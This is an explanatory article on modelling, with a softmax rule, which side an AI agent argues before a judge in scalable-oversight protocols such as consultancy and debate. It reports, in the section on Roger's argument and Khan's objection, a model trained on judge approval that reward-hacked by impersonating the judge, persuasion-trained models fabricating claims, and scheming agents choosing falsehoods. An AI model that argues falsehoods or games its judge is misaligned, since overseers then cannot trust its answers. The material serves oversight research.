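# Softmax choice as a model of which answer an agent will argue, and what its temperature parameter does

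## Why a model of the agent's choice is needed

In research on overseeing AI, softmax choice is a rule for predicting which side of a question an AI system will argue when its reward depends on persuading someone. The rule converts the difference between the rewards for arguing the true answer and the false one into a probability of arguing each. A number called the temperature sets how strongly the difference affects these probabilities. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used the rule to compare methods of scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or models.

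Suppose a reader has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cystic duct is the same as the bile duct. A language model has an article that settles the question, which the reader hasn't seen, and it argues for one answer. The reader then assigns a probability to each answer, and the model's score rises with the probability of the answer it argued for. The true answer is no, because the cystic duct connects the gallbladder to the bile duct. But the score depends only on how far the reader is persuaded, so the model gains from arguing for the true answer only if this reader is easier to convince of it than of the false one.

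The model in this story is the *agent*. The reader, who may be a person or a weaker model, is the *judge*. An *oversight protocol* is the set of rules for who argues, who answers whom, and how the judge's verdict becomes a score. The question about the ducts comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which compared several protocols across nine sets of questions.

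### Who picks the side

In *consultancy*, one agent argues for one answer, and the judge can question the agent. The judge gives a verdict after a fixed number of rounds. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two agents argue for opposite answers before the judge. The agents may write each round simultaneously or take turns, so that the second has read what the first wrote.

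Experimenters usually assign each agent the answer it must argue for. Kenton and colleagues ran every question through consultancy twice, once with the agent assigned the correct answer and once with the incorrect one. In *open consultancy*, the agent instead chooses which answer to defend. In *open debate*, one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer, and the other debater is assigned the remaining one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) loosens the rules further by letting the proposer write its own solution and letting the critic agree with it.

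The open versions look more like ordinary use, where a person asks a question and the model decides what to answer. But whether a protocol produces accurate judges then depends on which side the agent takes, and experimenters can't observe the agent people worry about, a highly capable one that pursues its score. They have to assume something about which side it would pick, and the softmax rule is one way to do that.

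The usual assumption is that a coin toss decides which answer the agent argues, and there are decent reasons for it. One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments gave the main one in a reply to a 2024 post on open consultancy. If a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses freely, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything, and differences between protocols become hard to see. With a 50/50 assignment, a judge who always defers scores about 50%, which is chance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add a statistical reason in *Confirmation bias*, that equal numbers of true and false cases give an experiment equal power to detect effects in both.

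Assigning the agent's answer by coin toss makes it argue for a falsehood half the time, whatever the reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that when debate beats this kind of consultancy, the result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged the same weakness in their own baseline. The coin toss is a sensible way to measure how much a judge can learn from an argument, but there is no good reason to expect it to predict what an agent will do unless the agent is indifferent to its score.

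When current models are allowed to choose, they mostly choose the true answer, but that may be because of how their developers trained them. Kenton and colleagues point out that all the models they used as agents had been fine-tuned for honesty, among other qualities. Their open consultancy also didn't have the model choose a side based on what would persuade the judge. They took existing consultancy runs and kept those in which the assigned side matched the answer the model gives when asked the question directly. This shows what the model believes, but not what it would argue if only persuasion mattered.

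The honest pick isn't very stable either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described a judge's personality to four models and asked which side of a moral or contentious question they would rather defend before that judge. The models tended to pick the view the judge presumably held over the view they had expressed earlier. This shows that a model's pick can change when it is given information about its audience. It doesn't show models choosing falsehoods, because the questions were subjective and had no correct answer.

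### A judge who believes everything

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with ignoring this using a protocol they call OpenTrust. The agent freely chooses an answer, and the judge assigns probability 1 to it. Since current language models are fairly truthful, the judge is fairly accurate. With a weak judge and a strong agent, OpenTrust would beat any serious protocol on accuracy, even though it provides no oversight.

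If we replace the agent with one that prefers to argue falsehoods, the judge's accuracy drops to zero even though the protocol is the same, so the high accuracy was a property of the agent. Protocols therefore shouldn't be ranked by judge accuracy alone. Accuracy depends on both the protocol and the answer the agent chose to argue, and we can't separate the two effects without a model of how the agent chooses.

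### Roger's argument and Khan's objection

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that letting an untrusted AI choose which side to argue can be safe if it is trained to be as convincing as possible.

Let $p_T$ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and let $p_F$ be the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the agent argues for that one. Roger calls these quantities convincingness. During training, the agent picks a side and writes a justification, and the judge estimates the probability that this side is correct, which becomes the agent's reward. After training, the side the agent picks on a new question is taken as the answer, without consulting the judge.

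If the agent knows $p_T$ and $p_F$ for a question, and training has worked, it picks the true answer when $p_T > p_F$ and the false answer when $p_F > p_T$. The agent's own preferences matter only in a tie, when an agent that wants to mislead can pick the false answer without losing anything. A coin toss would do better in that case, since it is right half the time. Roger's reply is that if you knew the question was a tie, you shouldn't have been consulting an AI about it.

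An agent's uncertainty about how convincing its argument will be can even help the judge. In one of Roger's toy models, the true side is slightly more convincing on average, but how convincing each argument is also depends on a lot of random noise. In debate, the judge compares two noisy arguments and does barely better than chance. The open consultant has to choose a side before it knows the noise, so its best policy is to always argue for the side with the higher average, which is the true one.

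Roger says that the judge should rate each justification as if a coin toss had decided which side the agent argued, and should not reason that a well-trained agent probably chose the right side. A judge who reasoned that way would end up trusting the agent completely and giving full reward to any answer, as in OpenTrust. Training could then no longer improve the agent, because every answer would earn the same reward.

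Akbir Khan, lead author on one of the main debate experiments of 2024, objected that Roger's reasoning treats convincingness as a property of the argument, when it depends on the protocol and the judge. Khan's example is the square root of 3. An expert can produce a plausible argument that it is irrational and another that it is rational, and a non-expert who sees only one of them may well accept it. In a debate the judge sees both and has to choose, and comparing them helps the judge choose correctly. So truth may be easier to argue in debate, but Khan sees no reason to expect $p_T > p_F$ in consultancy. Where the false side is more convincing, letting the agent choose its side is worse than tossing a coin, because a scheming agent will always choose the false one.

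Roger granted that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate when the AIs are very capable, and said that when this starts to matter is an empirical question. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement narrow. Both of them accept that an agent trained to persuade will argue for whichever answer is easiest to make persuasive. They disagree about whether that answer is the true one when the agent has no opponent.

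*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) now provides some evidence. It trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The model chose its own answers, so the single-player version of the experiment is close to Roger's open consultancy. In that version, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Less than a third of the way through training, the model was inserting text that impersonated the judge or an imagined critic, and it eventually did so in nearly every solution. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at about 74.7% and stayed near that level.

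On consultancy, this favors Khan's side of the argument. Early in training, the easiest way to convince the judge seems to have been to get the problem right, but later the agent found easier ways. But a model that fails a hard problem and then makes its wrong answer look right isn't quite choosing a falsehood over a truth it knows, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two cases. Debate also needed word limits on the critic. Without them, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, which the judge liked.

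Training for persuasion can also make arguments more convincing in ways that have little to do with the truth. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutor in historical Old Bailey cases, rewarding them almost entirely for shifting a model juror's belief. Against a stubborn juror, one model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutor always argued for conviction, so we can't tell from this experiment whether $p_T$ or $p_F$ gains more from such tactics, but either side can invent evidence.

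### Measuring the incentive directly

If the sign and size of the gap between $p_T$ and $p_F$ are what matter, one can measure the gap for each protocol and not argue about it in general. This is what Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose. They run the protocol twice on the same question, telling the agent to argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. The agent's score in each run is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the answer it argued, so $s_T = \log p_T$ and $s_F = \log p_F$. The *agent score difference*, or ASD, is the reward advantage of arguing the true answer:

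$$\text{ASD} = s_T - s_F = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

In the paper's example, $p_T$ is 0.8 and $p_F$ is 0.6, so the judge mostly accepts the truth when the agent argues it, and accepts the lie somewhat less readily. With natural logarithms, the ASD is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$. This is positive, so the agent scores slightly higher by arguing the truth.

Within each run, the judge's probabilities for the two answers sum to one. When the agent argues the truth, the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.2 to the false one. When the agent lies, the judge gives 0.6 to the false answer and 0.4 to the true one. $p_T = 0.8$ and $p_F = 0.6$ don't sum to one because they come from different runs, in which the judge has read different things. If the judge is easily led, both can be close to one. Elasky and colleagues saw a tendency of this kind in their experiments, where a one-sided defence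 raised the judge's agreement with both right and wrong solutions.

Simultaneous debate between identical debaters is the exception. The other debater always argues the opposite side, so the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we call "the agent". The two runs are therefore the same, and $p_F = 1 - p_T$. A judge who gives 0.8 to the truth gives 0.2 to the lie, and the ASD is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Khan also noted in the exchange with Roger that convincingness has to sum to one in debate but not in consultancy.

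Under OpenTrust, the judge gives probability 1 to either answer, so $p_T = p_F = 1$ and the ASD is zero. This is true even if the agent is honest, because the ASD compares the rewards the agent would get for arguing each answer, regardless of which one it prefers. However, the measure relies on the agent's ability to argue both sides in earnest when told to, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list as a limitation. A model that argues half-heartedly for the false answer will make $p_F$ too low and the protocol look better than it is.

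The ASD doesn't measure how often the judge will end up wrong. In the earlier example with 0.8 and 0.6, suppose the judge counts as right when the true answer gets more than half the probability. The judge is then always right if the agent always argues the truth, always wrong if the agent always lies, and right half the time if the agent chooses by coin toss. The ASD is 0.29 in all three cases. To get from the incentive to an expected result, we need the probability $q$ that the agent argues the true answer.

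The coin toss fixes $q$ at one half regardless of the 0.29 gap. Roger's perfectly informed agent has $q = 1$, and would even if the gap were 0.001. Neither model is very believable for an agent that is partway through training or has only a rough idea of what the judge will accept. Such an agent should favor the higher-scoring side, and favor it more strongly when the difference is large. The softmax rule produces this behavior by making the odds of arguing for the true answer rather than the false one grow exponentially with the ASD divided by the temperature. It approaches Roger's agent as the temperature approaches zero and the coin toss as the temperature goes to infinity.

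## Turning a score difference into a probability

The softmax rule gives the probability $q$ that the agent argues the true answer as

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\text{ASD}/\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ is the temperature, a positive number in the same units as the score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write the rule as $\exp(\text{ASD}/\beta)$ divided by $1 + \exp(\text{ASD}/\beta)$, which is the same thing once we divide top and bottom by the exponential. The odds of arguing true over false, $q/(1-q)$, are then $\exp(\text{ASD}/\beta)$. So the only thing that matters is how large the score difference is compared with the temperature.

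Take the earlier example, where $p_T = 0.8$, $p_F = 0.6$ and the ASD is 0.288. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. Dividing 0.288 by 0.5 gives 0.575, and the exponential of 0.575 is 1.78, so the agent is 1.78 times as likely to argue the truth as the lie. As a probability, that is 1.78/2.78, or 0.64. The same steps at other temperatures give:

| $\beta$ | ASD/$\beta$ | Odds of true over false | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
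| 10 | 0.029 | 1.03 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 1.33 | 0.571 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 1.78 | 0.640 |
| 0.1 | 2.88 | 17.8 | 0.947 |
| 0.05 | 5.75 | 315 | 0.997 |

Every row uses the same judge and the same arguments. At a temperature of 10 the agent argues the lie about half the time, and at 0.05 it does so about three times in a thousand. We can't determine the right temperature from the measured scores.

With log scores, the ASD is the logarithm of $p_T/p_F$, so the odds of arguing the truth are $p_T/p_F$ raised to the power $1/\beta$. If $p_T = 0.8$, $p_F = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, the odds are 0.8 to 0.6, so $q = 4/7$. In a simultaneous debate, where $p_T$ and $p_F$ sum to one, an agent with $\beta = 1$ argues the truth with the same probability that the judge gives to the truth. Other scoring rules produce a different score difference from the same judge, so this formula doesn't apply to them.

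The rule gives the higher probability to whichever answer the judge scores higher, whether or not that answer is true. If we swap the two scores, so that the judge gives 0.6 to the truth and 0.8 to the lie, the ASD becomes −0.288 and every $q$ in the table becomes $1 - q$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent then argues the lie 94.7% of the time.

As $\beta$ grows without bound, ASD/$\beta$ approaches zero, the odds approach 1, and $q$ approaches one half whatever the scores are. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, ASD/$\beta$ goes to plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of ASD, and $q$ goes to 1 if the truth scores higher and to 0 if the lie does. The formula divides by zero at $\beta = 0$, so "$\beta = 0$" is shorthand for this limit.

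When the two answers score equally, the ASD is zero, so the exponential is 1 and $q$ is one half at every positive temperature. An agent with $\beta = 0.001$ is equally likely to argue either answer in a tie, but if the lie scores just 0.01 higher, it argues the truth less than once in 20,000 questions. Under OpenTrust every question is a tie, so the model predicts an even split at any positive temperature. A version of the rule with a leaning can describe an agent that breaks ties toward one side.

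Many other S-shaped curves run from 0 to 1 and pass through one half at a tie. There are three well-known arguments for this one, and they differ in where the randomness comes from.

### Luce's choice axiom

The oldest argument rests on a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1957 and 1959 for choice probabilities to be consistent from one set of options to another. It requires no assumption about what goes on inside the agent. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) state the condition formally in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. Suppose a diner chooses among fish, steak and pasta. The probability of choosing fish from the full menu should equal the probability of choosing either fish or steak from that menu, times the probability of choosing fish when only fish and steak are available. Equivalently, the odds of fish against steak should stay the same whether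 or not pasta is on the menu.

Luce proved that if this holds, and every option has some chance of being picked, then each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. This resembles softmax, but it falls short in two ways for our purposes. First, the axiom restricts behavior only when there are at least three options, because with two answers we can write any $q$ between 0 and 1 as a ratio of weights. Second, it doesn't determine how an option's weight depends on its score. As Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice*, the weight can be any fixed function of the score, and the exponential is just one possibility.

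For example, the weight could be the score itself. An agent whose options score 8 and 6 would then pick the better one with probability 8/14, or 0.57. But adding 100 points to both scores lowers that probability to 108/214, or 0.505, even though the better option is still ahead by 2 points. One way to get the exponential is to require that adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Sandomirskiy and colleagues credit this step to a 2021 paper by Breitmoser.

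To see why it works, let $f(s)$ be the weight of an option with score $s$. The requirement is that

$$\frac{f(s_T + c)}{f(s_F + c)} = \frac{f(s_T)}{f(s_F)}$$

for every $c$. Rearranging, $f(s+c)/f(s)$ must be the same for all $s$, so adding $c$ to a score always multiplies its weight by the same factor. The only continuous functions that turn addition into multiplication this way are exponentials. If higher scores are to get higher weights, $f(s)$ must be proportional to $\exp(s/\beta)$ for some positive $\beta$. The argument doesn't say what $\beta$ is. It enters as a free constant.

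Sandomirskiy and colleagues give a different argument, which seems better suited to an agent that only ever chooses between two answers. Suppose the agent faces two unrelated questions and its total score is the sum of its scores on them. We could model each choice separately, or model a single choice among four combinations: truth on both, truth on the first only, truth on the second only, and lies on both. They require that the two models agree and that the choices on the two questions are statistically independent. They also require that higher-scoring options are at least as likely as lower-scoring ones, and that small changes in score cause only small changes in probability. Only the softmax rules meet all these conditions.

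The running example shows this agreement. Suppose both questions have an ASD of 0.288 and $\beta$ is 1. The four combinations of answers then have weights in the ratio 16 : 12 : 12 : 9. The probability that the agent argues for the truth on both questions is 16/49, which is 4/7 squared. The probability that it does so on the first question is 28/49, or 4/7, the same as when we consider that question alone. It is reasonable to require this agreement from a model of an AI agent, since otherwise our prediction for one question would depend on which other questions we happened to include.

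These arguments take randomness as part of the description. Luce wrote in 1977 that the axiom's greatest strength may be as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how literally this can be taken. They keep the axiom but drop the assumption that every option has some chance of being picked. The agent then narrows the menu to the options that are best by some consistent ranking, and randomizes among those. Roger's perfectly informed agent, which always takes the higher-scoring side, therefore satisfies Luce's axiom too. The softmax agent sometimes argues the lower-scoring side only because we assumed that every option has some chance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call that assumption "unduly restrictive", since it can force an agent to sometimes take a plainly worse action.

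### Noise in the scores

In the second argument, the agent always picks the side that looks better to it, but it can misjudge the scores. It perceives $s_T + \varepsilon_T$ for the true answer and $s_F + \varepsilon_F$ for the false one, where the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent random errors, and argues for the answer with the larger sum. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale $\beta$, meaning that the probability of an error below $x$ is $\exp(-\exp(-x/\beta))$, the agent's choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly.

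The proof is short. Suppose the error on the true answer happens to be $x$. The agent argues the truth if the error on the false answer is less than $x + \text{ASD}$, which has probability $\exp(-\exp(-(x+\text{ASD})/\beta))$. To get $q$, we average this over all values of $x$. With the substitution $t = \exp(-x/\beta)$, the average becomes

$$q = \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, e^{-t \exp(-\text{ASD}/\beta)}\, dt = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\text{ASD}/\beta)}$$

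People usually credit this result to the economist Daniel McFadden, whose *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* circulated as a working paper in 1972 and was published in 1974. McFadden gives others more credit in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), a survey of the field. It traces the idea of choosing by a noisy score to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who used normally distributed noise in 1927. A. Marley found the construction that leads to Luce's formula, and Luce and Suppes reported it in 1965. McFadden added the converse, that if the errors are independent and identically distributed and the choices follow Luce's formula, the errors must have this distribution. Heckman's lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) note that the proof needs a further technical condition, called translation completeness. Both McFadden and Heckman call the distribution "Weibull",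 a name statisticians now mostly use for a different distribution.

We can't infer from an agent's choices between two answers that its errors are Gumbel, even if those choices follow softmax. Only the difference between the two errors affects the choice, and softmax requires that difference to follow a logistic distribution. Gumbel errors produce such a difference, but so do Gumbel errors with their signs reversed.

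This derivation interprets the temperature $\beta$ as the scale of the Gumbel error in the agent's estimate of each score. Each error has a standard deviation of about $1.28\beta$, and the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about $1.81\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent's estimate of the gap is typically off by about 0.18. The real gap is 0.288, so the agent usually gets the sign of the gap right. At $\beta = 1$, the typical error is 1.81, more than six times the gap, so the agent's choice is mostly random.

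Using Gumbel rather than normal noise makes little difference in the middle of the curve. At $\beta = 0.1$, Gumbel noise gives $q = 0.947$, and normal noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.944. The difference matters much more at the extremes. When the truth scores higher by ten temperatures, the softmax agent still argues the lie about once in 22,000 questions, while the agent with normal noise does so about twice in a hundred million. The model's estimate of how often an agent will do something rare and bad therefore depends heavily on the shape of the noise, which ordinary choice data would hardly reveal.

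The randomness in the model can come from the agent or from differences between questions. McFadden notes that a single person who draws new tastes before each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes, from which the experimenter draws at random. Similarly, if $q$ is 0.64, the agent might argue the truth in 64% of repeated runs on the same question. Or it might always make the same choice on any given question, and argue the truth on 64% of the questions with the same measured ASD, because those questions differ in ways the experimenter hasn't measured. The expected judge score is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent argues the lie every time on particular questions, so running the protocol again won't help.

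If different agents have different amounts of noise, their average behavior isn't softmax at any single temperature, so a temperature fitted at one score difference can be quite wrong at another. Sandomirskiy and colleagues find that dropping the requirement that choices on unrelated questions are independent leaves such mixtures. Suppose half the agents have $\beta = 0.1$ and half have $\beta = 1$. On our example they argue the truth 75.9% of the time on average, as would a single agent with a temperature of about 0.25. But if the ASD rises to 1, that single agent would argue the truth 98% of the time, and the mixed group only 87%.

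### A trade between score and entropy

In the third derivation the agent knows the scores and randomizes anyway, because being consistent is costly. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a choice between two options it is

$$H(q) = -q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

which is zero if the agent always makes the same choice, and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.69, for a coin toss. Suppose the agent chooses $q$ to maximize its expected score plus $\beta$ times the entropy:

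$$q\, s_T + (1-q)\, s_F + \beta H(q)$$

Raising $q$ slightly changes the expected score at a rate of $s_T - s_F$, which is the ASD, and changes the entropy term at a rate of $\beta \log\frac{1-q}{q}$. At the best $q$ the two rates cancel, so

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{ASD}}{\beta}$$

and this is the softmax rule again. The objective curves downward everywhere between 0 and 1, so there is only one maximum.

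In the running example with $\beta = 1$, always arguing the truth has no entropy, so its total is just its expected score, −0.223. A coin toss has a lower expected score, −0.367, but its entropy brings the total to 0.326. Arguing the truth with the softmax probability of 4/7 gives a total of 0.336. The coin toss is nearly optimal at this temperature because the possible gain in score is small compared with the entropy term.

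Economists usually interpret the entropy term as a cost of some kind, because it would be odd for an agent to want entropy for its own sake. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite Mattsson and Weibull (2002) for a version based on costly effort, and Matějka and McKay (2015) for one based on costly attention. In the attention version, the decision maker doesn't know the payoffs at first and can learn about them at a cost. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the temperature as the cost of one unit of information. When that cost is zero, the decision maker always finds the best option, and when it's very high, it isn't worth learning anything.

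The attention model fits a persuading agent fairly well. The agent has to work out which answer this particular judge will accept, perhaps by drafting both arguments and comparing them, and it may prefer to use that computation to write one good argument. But the model gives the plain softmax rule only if the agent starts with no expectation that one side is easier to argue. An agent that has learned that the truth is usually easier to argue would favor it even before looking at the question.

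All three derivations give the same formula, so we can't tell which one is right from a record of the agent's choices at fixed scores. They differ in what could change the temperature. If the randomness comes from the agent's errors about the judge, more experience with that judge should lower $\beta$. If it comes from the effort of thinking, faster or less effortful reasoning should lower $\beta$. Luce's axiom gives no reason to expect either effect. The error and effort accounts both suggest that more capable agents will have lower temperatures, other things being equal, so a value estimated on today's models may not hold for later ones.

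### How large a gap the agent needs, and what it loses

The logarithm of the odds is ASD/$\beta$, so plotting it against ASD gives a straight line through zero with slope $1/\beta$. Doubling the score difference therefore squares the odds. In the example at $\beta = 0.5$, the odds are 1.78 to 1, and with twice the gap they would be 3.16 to 1. Because the relationship is linear, the slope can be estimated from observed choices by ordinary logistic regression.

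We can also use the line to find how large a gap the agent needs to reach a given reliability. For the agent to argue the truth 90% of the time, the odds must be 9 to 1, so the ASD must be $\beta \log 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. For 99%, it must be $\beta \log 99$, or about $4.6\beta$. Each further factor of ten in the odds adds about $2.3\beta$ to the required ASD.

With log scores and $\beta = 1$, an agent argues the truth 90% of the time only if $p_T$ is nine times $p_F$. Since $p_T$ can't exceed 1, the judge must assign the lie a probability of at most 0.11 even after hearing the agent argue for it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 1.25 is enough. Near a tie, $q \approx \frac12 + \frac{\text{ASD}}{4\beta}$, so a small improvement to a protocol has ten times as much effect on an agent with a temperature of 0.1 as on one with a temperature of 1.

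We can also ask how much score the agent gives up by behaving this way. When the ASD is positive, an agent that always argued the truth would earn $s_T$. The softmax agent argues the lie with probability $1-q$ and loses the ASD each time it does, so its expected loss is

$$\text{ASD} \times (1-q) = \frac{\text{ASD}}{1 + \exp(\text{ASD}/\beta)}$$

When the ASD is negative, the same formula holds with its absolute value. In the running example, the loss is 0.123 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.015 at $\beta = 0.1$.

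This loss is never more than about $0.28\beta$. When the gap is small, the agent often picks the worse side but loses little by it, and when the gap is large, it rarely picks the worse side. The loss is greatest at an ASD of about $1.28\beta$, where the agent picks the better side 78% of the time. With log scores and $\beta = 1$, this maximum loss equals the drop in score when the judge's probability for the agent's answer falls by about a quarter.

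The bound helps in judging whether a value of $\beta$ is plausible. An agent with a temperature of 1 may score up to 0.28 points per question less than it could. That seems like a lot for a model trained hard on exactly this score, at least if it has had enough practice to learn which side scores higher, but quite plausible for a model that has never seen the judge before.

But the bound covers only the agent's loss. At $\beta = 0.1$ and an ASD of 0.128, the agent loses only about 0.028 points per question compared with always telling the truth, but it argues the lie 22% of the time. If the judge believes those lies, more than a fifth of the verdicts will be wrong. A protocol can reward the truth in every case and still get many lies if the reward is too small for the agent to notice or care about.

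### Softmax in reinforcement learning

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their rule "softmax action selection", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. In reinforcement learning, the randomness is used for exploration, which means trying options that look worse in order to learn more about them. The standard illustration is a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown average payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may have an unlucky start on the best machine and never go back to it.

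The simplest method is to play the best-looking machine most of the time and a random one otherwise. The usual objection, given in Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, is that when such a learner explores, it is as likely to try a hopeless machine as a promising one. Under the softmax rule, which they call Boltzmann exploration, the learner plays each machine with a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{estimated payout}/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature, so promising machines get more of the exploratory plays. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits softmax action selection to a 1990 paper by Bridle, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces the underlying idea to Luce's axiom.

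Because the randomness is meant to help the system learn, designers usually lower the temperature as learning goes on. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyzes a version of the method in which the temperature at step $n$ is inversely proportional to the logarithm of $n$ plus a constant. If one action looks better than another by a fixed amount, the odds of taking the worse one fall as a power of the number of steps, so the learner explores less and less but never stops entirely. Researchers disagree about whether such schedules are worthwhile. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that learning can be needlessly slow unless designers tune the schedule very carefully, and the 2014 bandit study kept the temperature fixed because earlier experiments had found no practical advantage in lowering it.

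Softmax is also flawed as a method of exploration because it ignores how uncertain each estimate is, as *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) points out. A machine the gambler has played twice gets the same probability as one played a thousand times if their average payouts so far are equal, although playing the first again would teach the gambler far more. The paper's remedy starts from the Gumbel derivation above, which treats a softmax choice as picking the largest of several noisy values.

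We can't learn much from this about the temperature of an agent that argues before a judge. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists exploration and the interpretation of observed decisions as separate settings with a tension between taking the best action and neglecting the others, and the oversight model belongs to the second. In exploration, the designer picks a temperature that should lead to high rewards later, whereas the temperature in the oversight model is an assumption about how an agent behaves, and a good value predicts the agent's choices. The flaw that the 2017 paper found is a reason not to explore with softmax, but it isn't evidence that agents don't choose according to softmax.

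The scores in the formula also differ. A learner that explores applies softmax to its own estimates, which may be badly wrong early on. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues apply it to their own measured scores, which the agent may never have seen. In their model, $\beta$ therefore reflects both what the agent doesn't know about those scores and any randomness in how it acts on what it does know. An engineer can lower an exploring learner's temperature directly, but an arguing agent's temperature falls only if the agent becomes more responsive to the judge's scores.

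## Setting the temperature and the scoring rule together

The softmax rule divides a score difference by β, so β has the same units as the score, and we can't interpret a value such as $\beta = 1$ without knowing the scoring rule. If we multiplied every score by ten and left β at 1, the model would predict a much more decisive agent, although only the scale of the scores had changed. Changing the base of a logarithm has a similar but smaller effect. The running example, with $p_T = 0.8$ and $p_F = 0.6$, has an ASD of 0.288 in natural logarithms and 0.415 in base 2, which at $\beta = 1$ give $q = 0.571$ and $q = 0.602$ respectively.

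*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines the two usual scoring rules, the log score and the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. The Brier score is based on the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Both are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

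Properness is a good reason to use these rules to score the judge, who states a probability, but not the agent, which doesn't. Any increasing function of the judge's probability for the agent's answer rewards the agent for persuasion. These functions differ in how much the reward rises for a given increase in probability, so β has to be set for the function used. If developers have trained the agent on a particular reward, the model should use that reward. Otherwise, the choice of rule is another assumption about the agent.

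### Log scores and probability matching

With log scores, the softmax rule becomes

$$q = \frac{p_T^{1/\beta}}{p_T^{1/\beta} + p_F^{1/\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is $p_T/(p_T + p_F)$. In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, that is the judge's probability for the truth, as we saw earlier.

Psychologists call this pattern *probability matching*. Suppose a light is randomly red on 60% of trials and green on the rest. A person who matches predicts red 60% of the time and is right on 52% of trials, but would be right on 60% by always predicting red. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* uses the formula $p^\kappa/(p^\kappa + (1-p)^\kappa)$ to model how often a person guesses that a given one of two stimuli will come next, where $p$ is the person's probability for that stimulus. A $\kappa$ of 0 gives random guessing, 1 gives matching, and very large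 values give the best guess every time. For an agent in a simultaneous debate with log scores, $\kappa$ is $1/\beta$.

Matching is also a case of Luce's rule. Bayes' formula gives the probability of a hypothesis as its support (its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence) divided by the total support of all the hypotheses. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* points out that this is Luce's ratio with support as the weight.

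There is little reason to think agents behave as if $\beta = 1$, though all this can make it look like a natural default. Even people don't always match probabilities. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, had observers go through each block of trials twice. A matcher that picks one of two answers with probability 4/7 decides afresh on each pass, so it repeats its response only 51% of the time. Practiced observers were more consistent than the matching models predict. The analogy is also loose, because these observers would be matching their own beliefs, whereas a debater with $\beta = 1$ matches the judge's.

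The power formula in general has somewhat better support than an exponent of 1. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* compares two models of a noisy observer, one with random errors in its beliefs and one that forms its beliefs from a limited number of samples. Both produce choices close to a power function of the beliefs. An agent with a noisy idea of what the judge will believe might choose in a similar way, which would be a reason to use log scores. But this result is about models of human perception, so it is only weak evidence here.

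### What goes wrong with log scores

Log differences have no upper limit. If the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.99 and the lie 0.01, the ASD is 4.6. If the judge gives the lie a probability of zero, the ASD is infinite. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use log scores in their equations "for elegance" but recommend negative Brier scores in practice to avoid infinities.

Very large values can distort averages even when they are finite. Suppose that on 99 questions the lie scores 0.1 higher than the truth, and on one question the judge is almost certain of the truth and assigns the lie a probability of one in a million. The ASD on that last question is 13.8, and the average over all 100 is about +0.04. The protocol appears to reward honesty even though the lie scores higher on 99 of the questions. With Brier scores, the ASD on any question cannot exceed 2.

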